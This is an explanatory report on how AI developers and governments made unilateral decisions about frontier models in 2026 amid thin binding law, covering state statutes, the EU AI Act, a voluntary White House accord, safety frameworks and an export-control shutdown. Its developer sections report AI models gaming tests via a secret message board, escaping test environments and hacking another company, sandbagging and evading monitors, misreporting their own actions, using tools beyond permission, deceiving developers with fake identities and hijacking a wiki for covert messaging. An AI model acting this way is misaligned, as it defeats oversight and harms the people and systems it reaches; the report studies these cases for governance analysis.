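# Acting before the law: unilateral decisions by AI developers and governments while frontier AI lacks binding rules

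## Which binding rules exist for frontier AI, and what counts as acting outside the law?

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs for a user, but the same abilities can help someone break into a hospital's network or plan a biological attack. Decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, with which safeguards and when to withdraw it therefore affect many people who have no say in them.

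In older industries, a statute usually determines who may decide whether a product can be sold. A drug company needs a regulator's approval before it sells a new medicine, and the regulator can order the medicine off the market only on grounds and through procedures set by a legislature. Frontier AI has few such statutes, and companies and officials have made these decisions anyway. In 2026 a company cancelled a finished model on its own judgement, and the US government took two released models offline by letter. Both were unilateral actions, meaning decisions with large effects on others that one company or government office makes without the consent of those affected or a shared procedure.

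Such decisions fall wholly or partly in a governance gap, a period or area of conduct in which no binding rule written for frontier AI applies. An AI company inside the gap still has to obey the general law on contracts, negligence, computer crime, exports and consumer protection. So an act within the gap can be plainly illegal, or it can be left entirely to the company. The gap's boundaries vary by country and, in the United States, by state.

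### Federal policy and state law in the United States

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, and three major proposals were pending in early December 2026. President Trump instead set up a voluntary scheme by executive order in June 2026. Developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days' access to a powerful new model before releasing it more widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under section three, the order creates no mandatory licence or pre-clearance requirement.

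A developer cannot look up whether the June order covers its model, because the National Security Agency sets the threshold through a classified benchmark. In early August, officials and the leading companies met at the White House to end the confusion over how Washington regulates these models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules would stay out of public view. The rules are voluntary, so ignoring them breaks no law, but companies that sell to the government, or fear it, may follow the rules anyway. The order also gives agencies a role in choosing a model's early users, and Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, saw a danger that officials could use that role against companies that have fallen out with the administration.

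Binding American rules on frontier AI come from three states. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws cover any company whose models people in those states can use, wherever the company has its offices.

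| Law | Signed | First duties begin | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | One, when a developer becomes large enough |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 January 2028 | Every year from 2028 |

In December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state laws that developers must already obey. Illinois's law has drawn the most attention because it requires a yearly audit, which no other state does. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) compares this with the single audit in New York's law. But the audits are still more than a year away. The parts of the Illinois law that take effect on 1 January 2027 are a duty for companies to file yearly statements about their ownership and contacts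 and a ban on materially false claims about catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

The state laws mainly require developers to document their safety practices. In Illinois, a large developer will have to publish a safety framework, meaning its own rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before use or release. The framework must cover how the company judges whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, who approves deployment, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. The company must follow its framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts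 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

Those obligations are real, but they leave a large gap. Neither California's statute nor Illinois's sets a level of danger above which a developer must hold a model back, and neither lets an official approve or block a release. Companies set their own thresholds for the topics the legislature picks. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the Illinois debate that the audit requirement would force private parties into highly subjective judgements. The objection has some force, since an auditor will measure each company against a standard the company drafted. It also shows how much of the substance private parties still decide after a state has legislated.

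The companies have nonetheless begun to treat the three laws as a national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states hold about 20 percent of the country's population but 40 percent of its AI market.

The Trump administration has been trying to curb state AI laws since December 2025. An executive order of 11 December created a task force to challenge them in court, and directed the Commerce Secretary to identify "onerous" ones and agencies to restrict certain federal grants to the states that have them, as Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* summarises. The grants include broadband money, which Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* put at about $21 billion. The White House has also drafted a policy framework that would override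 state AI laws, but AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists it as proposed, not enacted.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, proposed a policy statement on companies that change a model's outputs to satisfy a state law. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving users if the change makes the system behave differently from what they expect and the company fails to disclose it properly. Wanting to comply with the state law would be no defence. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that the theory may leave companies unsure which government to obey until a court has tested it. The theory is more relevant to laws about discrimination in hiring or lending than to the frontier laws, which concern disclosure and safety procedures.

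None of this has repealed a state statute. An executive order cannot do that. It takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and until one comes, developers have to obey state law. The pressure may matter more to a state that has not yet legislated than to the three that have, because its legislature can still decide that a law is not worth the lawsuits and lost grants.

### Europe, China and the shape of the gap

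The European Union's AI Act goes further and has bound providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document how they built the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers. It can also call on a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the provider if it refuses. No statute written for AI gives an American official a comparable power.

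The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit. The delay is significant for employers and banks but changes much less for a frontier developer, whose duties apply to the model, not to what a customer later does with it.

China requires providers of public generative AI services to follow content rules. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. China also requires labels on AI-generated material. It has no comprehensive AI statute, and its existing rules deal far more with content than with catastrophic risk from the most capable models.

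The legal gap is therefore partial. If a model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, its provider has the full set of systemic-risk duties in the EU, but none of the three American state laws applies to it. California's law would apply to a model trained with ten times as much compute, but only to how the developer assesses and reports on it. A company that finishes a model and never releases it breaks no rule in any of these places, because nobody has a legal duty to sell an AI model. The gap is widest in the United States, especially on who may stop a model and on what grounds, which is the question that matters most in a crisis.

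### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the White House tried to fill some of the gap in the rules without legislating. President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for all AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The signing followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and incidents at Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

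The document is about a page long, apart from the signatures. It describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
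- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check from outside.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone below it and sees that repairs happen.

The arrangement resembles the way banks supervise their own risk-taking. It is a sensible design, but no one outside the company can require it. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the signatories did not agree on a testing method, as Business Standard pointed out. The Accord contains no penalties and does not cover companies that did not sign. Trump called it "morally binding" and likened it to a constitution. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

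The most detailed criticism of the wording, in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, came from a former staff member of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. When CFIUS makes an agreement with a company, the law requires the terms to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Accord does badly by that standard. In its main sentence, the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, which is not an obligation anyone can breach. The former official finds the firmer word "will" only in a promise to hold regular meetings. That reading is slightly too harsh, because the closing lines, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, state that the companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not a law ever requires it.

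The promises became more definite on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. SpaceX attended for Musk's AI business. According to the White House statement in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and board committees "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance. From 1 January 2027, outsiders will be able to ask whether each company has an auditor, but the statement attached no consequence to not having one. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* had found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord.

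Voluntary pledges may still be enforceable. In 2023, when the Biden White House obtained a similar set of pledges, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* that the FTC could hold companies to them. The FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks a public promise to consumers may be deceiving them, even if it was free not to make the promise and made it in a blog post or speech rather than a contract. The FTC had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring personal data from Europe. Vague drafting offers limited protection, because the agency considers the net impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer. Kelley Drye adds that the states have nearly identical powers.

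This theory applies best to the Accord where a company states a checkable fact. If a company announces in January that an independent auditor is at work when it has hired nobody, it has made an ordinary false statement. A company that misses the deadline and admits it is much harder to pursue under the theory, and one that hires a lenient auditor is harder still. Kelley Drye also conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to decide how far the theory extends.

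It is uncertain whether the FTC would choose to act against a signatory. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, in line with a White House instruction to review orders that burden AI innovation. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that now meets the signatories. But Ferguson has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, after a series of break-ins by autonomous AI systems, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). State attorneys general, who don't need federal permission to sue, seem more likely to do so. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when the 2023 pledges were made public, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution'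 signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

### Four kinds of action that people call "extralegal"

Commentators tend to call any drastic decision about frontier AI "extralegal" because so much is left to private judgement, unfinished bills and old statutes. The word covers at least four different things. To illustrate them, suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has trained a model that is extraordinarily good at finding flaws in the software that runs power grids.

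Discretion where law is silent is a lawful choice that no rule requires or forbids. Larkfield's directors use it when they read the test results, decide that no safeguard is good enough and shelve the model. Customers and investors may object, but nobody had a legal right to the product. Reckless choices also count. If no rule forbids the release, Larkfield would be using the same discretion by selling the model despite the test results.

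Informal pressure is a request or threat that officials make without a legal order. For example, a senior official might phone Larkfield's chief executive and remark that the government will remember a release when the company's contracts come up for renewal. If Larkfield gives way, it has no written order to appeal, and it may later describe the decision as its own. Such pressure can be unlawful, though it is difficult to prove what someone meant in a phone call. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties to punish or suppress views the government dislikes.

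Disputed authority is official action under an existing statute when it is disputed whether the statute covers the case. For example, an agency orders Larkfield to suspend the model under a 1970s law on the shipment of dangerous goods, and Larkfield's lawyers reply that giving customers access to software over a network is not shipment. Both sides claim to be following the law, and a court can decide which is right, though perhaps not for a year.

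Open breach is action that the actor knows is illegal and publicly defends as necessary. Larkfield learns that a rival is about to release a similar model with no safeguards. Its engineers break into the rival's servers and delete the model. The chief executive then announces what they did, admits it was a crime and says there was no other way to keep the lights on. An official could do the equivalent by sending police to switch off the rival's data centre after government lawyers had advised that no statute allowed it. Quietly breaking the law for profit is not open breach, because the actor offers the public no defence of necessity.

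Real cases will not always be this easy to classify. Suppose an agency writes to Larkfield asking it to delay the release by 30 days, and mentions that its lawyers are studying whether an old statute would support an order. A useful test is what Larkfield would be disobeying if it refused. At this stage it would not be disobeying anything, so the letter is informal pressure, even though it is official. If the agency issues the order and cites the statute, the case becomes one of disputed authority, and Larkfield can challenge the order in court. Larkfield may well behave the same way in both situations, so outsiders easily confuse them.

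Using a single label does harm because each kind of action raises a different question. When Larkfield shelves its model, the directors have no lawbreaking to excuse, but one can ask whether they chose well and whether a private company should have had that choice at all. The telephone call raises the questions of whether the company really consented and whether anyone kept a record. The order under the shipping statute raises a question of legal interpretation. Only the break-in needs a theory of when necessity can excuse knowingly breaking the law, which is by far the hardest thing to supply.

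Conflating the four makes it easy to argue, wrongly, that a deliberate breach of the law in a good cause is only one more step beyond what companies and officials already do. They do take momentous decisions about AI without specific legal authority, and the argument depends on calling all of those decisions extralegal. But a company that declines to sell a product has not moved any closer to breaking the law. The same confusion leads critics to treat a cautious company as though it had usurped a public power merely because no statute required it to be cautious.

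In its strict sense, "extralegal" describes only open breach of the law. The people affected may care little about these distinctions, because a hospital that loses a model it depends on has lost it whether the cause was a boardroom vote, a telephone call or an order. They can fairly complain about unilateral action even when the decision was lawful, since their complaint concerns who decided and whom they consulted, which is separate from whether the decision broke the law. A legislature could address that complaint by requiring notice or consultation.

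## What have developers decided on their own?

Few laws specify when a developer must hold a model back, so the leading companies have written their own safety frameworks. Some of the biggest decisions of 2026 followed from these frameworks, while others were judgements by the company that its framework did not require.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three AI abilities that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical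 threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

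The process starts with automated tests. Staff decide beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, then send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can accept the results or ask for deeper work, such as attempts by outside specialists to misuse the model. It makes a "holistic" judgement on all the evidence, so a high score alone does not decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the group finds that it has, it reviews a second report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

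The group cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and may act without waiting for the group. The board can reverse that decision. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the chief executive can also rewrite the rules meant to restrain the chief executive, subject to the board. One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

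Anthropic's case shows why it matters that developers can amend their own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. The argument is serious, but a developer could use it against almost any burdensome safety promise. Anthropic also didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the change.

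OpenAI also sets out its legal duties in a separate document, the governance framework it published in May. When announcing that document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. To enforce a rule found only in the Preparedness Framework, a regulator would first have to show that it was a legal commitment. It might be easier to use the law on deceptive business practices.

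### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to put on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Because this ability could help attackers break into software as well as help defenders repair it, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, under the name Project Glasswing. These terms are separate from Anthropic's limits on military use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called the restriction unusual.

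Anthropic also held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely from 24 February. The review, the company's first of this kind, assessed whether the model might damage internal systems. Outside testers, including government organisations, later examined the model for several kinds of risk. Anthropic considered their results and made the release decision itself.

A footnote in the system card states that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The company's own rules would therefore apparently have allowed it to sell Mythos Preview to everyone. Because neither the law nor those rules required the restriction, it is an unusually clear case of a developer using its own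 discretion, and it did not oblige Anthropic to act the same way next time.

The law required very little. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* notes that no regulator had the authority to demand the restriction. The EU's AI Act obliged Anthropic to reduce systemic risks but did not specify by how much, and regulators could not enforce it for another four months. California required disclosure, and New York's law had not taken effect. The article adds that no government could have stopped a general release, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Washington's taking two released models offline by letter the same year.

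Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but Just Security notes that within weeks there were reports that unauthorised users had got into it and other Anthropic models. In June Anthropic released a safer version.

### OpenAI pauses work on Astra and then releases it

OpenAI's decisions in August came after a serious failure in its own testing. Through May and June, models taking cybersecurity tests used a secret message board to swap ideas for cheating, and staff didn't notice for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The models eventually reached the internet. Staff cleaned up the compromised system, but two days later the models got out again. OpenAI shut them down only after they broke into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July.

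Test results for Astra, a newer model that had no part in the break-in, raised a related worry. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training. It also planned tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, which no federal statute required it to do.

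Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Under the new monitoring rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

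OpenAI did not halt all development under its own rule. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs waited. OpenAI could argue that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it was specifying the necessary safeguards as it went. But its 2025 framework gave examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote there that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described a revision as future work, and two weeks later it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard and judged its own compliance with it within the same few weeks.

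Employees may have been a stronger check than the written procedure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four recent departures from senior safety and ethics posts, including that of the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued there that more researchers would have left without a pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the pause could guide responses to later safety concerns.

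Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. By then, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development. An agreement among rivals to slow down could raise questions of antitrust law. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

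OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it gave Astra a firm Critical rating, the first for any of its models, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had built a complete attack on a well-defended browser, escaped the browser's protections and run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

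The same announcement declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's evidence included two comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59 percent for Sol.
- In a simulated test with tempting but forbidden targets, Sol tried to reach them 56 percent of the time when production safeguards were off. Astra never did.

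OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At first, it reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model before other users. No American official had to approve any of this. In the EU, OpenAI had to assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission could have asked it to restrict the model, but the company did not need permission to start selling.

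Some of the published evidence was unfavourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain more fully how its alignment tests related to the model's training, and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, objected to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use, and criticised Anthropic for doing the same.

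### The September halt and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

By late September OpenAI had again halted training of its most advanced models, after an agent got past filters restricting its internet access and interacted with a public chatbot. Training was still on hold on 29 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, and OpenAI had introduced monitoring meant to flag abnormal behaviour within 15 minutes. As in August, the company decided when to stop and would decide when to resume. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, but the request would bind the company only if a judge granted it.

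On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. For example, it used external tools and services without asking permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also credited it with fixing the "laziness" of earlier models.

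OpenAI will use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the failures and train again with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Press accounts of the cancellation, all drawing on a Wall Street Journal interview with Jain, mention no regulator or outside tester who took part in the decision. No law required OpenAI to cancel the release or to consult anyone before deciding.

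### One set of rules, two outcomes

Within a month, OpenAI had released a model with its highest danger rating and refused to release that model's successor. The decisions are compatible because the Critical rating measures what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests of how it tends to behave. A developer can reasonably release a highly capable model that follows instructions and withhold another that lies about what it has done. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits better than its predecessor had, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse.

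However, the framework did not require either decision. It allows OpenAI to use one or more of several arguments to show that a misaligned model is safe enough, for example that the model follows instructions, that monitors will catch bad behaviour, or that the model lacks the access it would need to do harm. Under the framework, OpenAI could also have justified releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with heavier monitoring, or withholding GPT-6 Astra because it could sometimes evade its monitors. The framework sets no maximum rate of deception, so OpenAI itself had to set the "bar" that Jain mentioned.

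The decision seems to have rested largely on comparison with the previous model. That standard is weak when the previous model took part in a break-in, and the result depends heavily on who runs the tests. On 28 September, the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the released GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, it had created fake identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. OpenAI had called this its most aligned model to date. If the institute's result had arrived a month earlier, the same framework could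 have supported a refusal.

The commercial stakes also differed. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's attempt to overtake Anthropic. By the time GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests, OpenAI already had a strong model on sale and could retrain the new one. The cancellation still hurt OpenAI, because it came a day before the company's developer conference and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. There is no evidence that money decided either case, but the rule is so flexible that outsiders cannot exclude the possibility.

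### Who should make the decision?

Jasper Jackson, writing in the publication Transformer the day after the cancellation, thought that OpenAI had made the right decision and deserved credit, but he objected to the company making that decision itself. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had been slow to disclose incidents, though his main point applies to every developer. Each has a strong financial reason to have the best model on the market, and companies that are behind, such as Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI, have even more reason to ignore safety concerns. He wanted governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

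A reader replied beneath the article that OpenAI had created the model, so only OpenAI could decide not to release it. This is a convincing defence of the cancellation, because nobody had a right to buy GPT-6.1 Astra and a company needs no permission to withhold its own product. But it does not answer Jackson's larger complaint, because OpenAI was almost as free to sell the model as to cancel it. A regulator with the power Jackson wants would block some releases but never force one, so a developer could still withhold a model and would lose only the freedom to release one the regulator had blocked.

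The reply is also weaker when a company withholds a model from most people but gives it to a few. When Anthropic chose partners for Mythos Preview, it decided which organisations could use the model first to look for flaws in their software. A small water utility outside the programme had no claim to the model and no say in the selection, but the selection affected its safety. Anthropic had good reasons to start with organisations whose software many others use, but choosing who gets protection first is closer to a public function than declining to sell something is.

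Refusing to release a model also doesn't remove the danger inside the company. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased at the time, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Just Security proposed letting regulators test a finished model and pause its release, without interfering in training or internal testing. That power would cover a decision like the one on GPT-6 Astra, but it would not have applied to the break-in, which happened during an internal test.

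### Decisions not to disclose

Outsiders can judge a company's restraint only if they learn what went wrong, and companies have had much control over that too. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months. They wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers uncovered the episode, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The European Commission then said it had received a formal incident report but would not say when, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and it stayed secret* (2026).

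The date matters because a binding rule may have applied here, unlike in the release decisions. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on severity. It also calls for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, *Serious Incident Reporting*, 2025). The duty already existed in the spring, although the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching it until August.

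It is less clear whether the wiki counted as a serious incident. The code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* argues that a dormant site full of agents' messages fits neither category neatly. Filing a report does not settle the question, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If the takeover was a serious incident and OpenAI knew about it for months, its silence probably broke the law, though this would not have been open breach because the company never defended the delay as necessary. If the takeover fell outside the reporting duty, OpenAI's silence was a lawful but poor use of its discretion.

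It is also possible that OpenAI did not know there was anything to report, since its staff missed the secret message board for weeks. That excuse is weaker in the Australian case, in which OpenAI's agents accessed government medical data and, according to Jackson, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. In September OpenAI also disclosed more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images to photo-sharing websites.

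When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, the company said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish its own disclosure framework within weeks.

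## How did the US government take a released model offline without an AI statute?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public. Three days later it switched the model off for all customers worldwide, because the US Commerce Department had sent it a letter under export-control law. Congress passed that law to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals, and the government had never used it to halt a commercial AI model. The order lasted 18 days. That spring and summer, officials also pressed Anthropic and OpenAI, without issuing an order, to limit access to other models.

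### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day, and both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic had told the government the planned release date several times, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

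Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. Officials had approved access to Mythos for 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, the events in the days after Fable's release triggered the order but were not its only cause.

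A warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, triggered the government's action. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and the company had reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every lab's frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

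On Friday officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He gave no reason for the restriction but warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The executive order on voluntary testing that President Trump had signed ten days earlier created no licence requirement.

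### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Lutnick's letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable, but it affected them because export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Releasing such technology to an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore counts as an export to India, though releasing it to a permanent resident does not. The licence requirement covered customers in Paris, visa holders in Ohio and some of Anthropic's staff.

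The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A network address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. The company had hundreds of millions of users and faced criminal penalties for serving those the order barred, so it cut off everyone.

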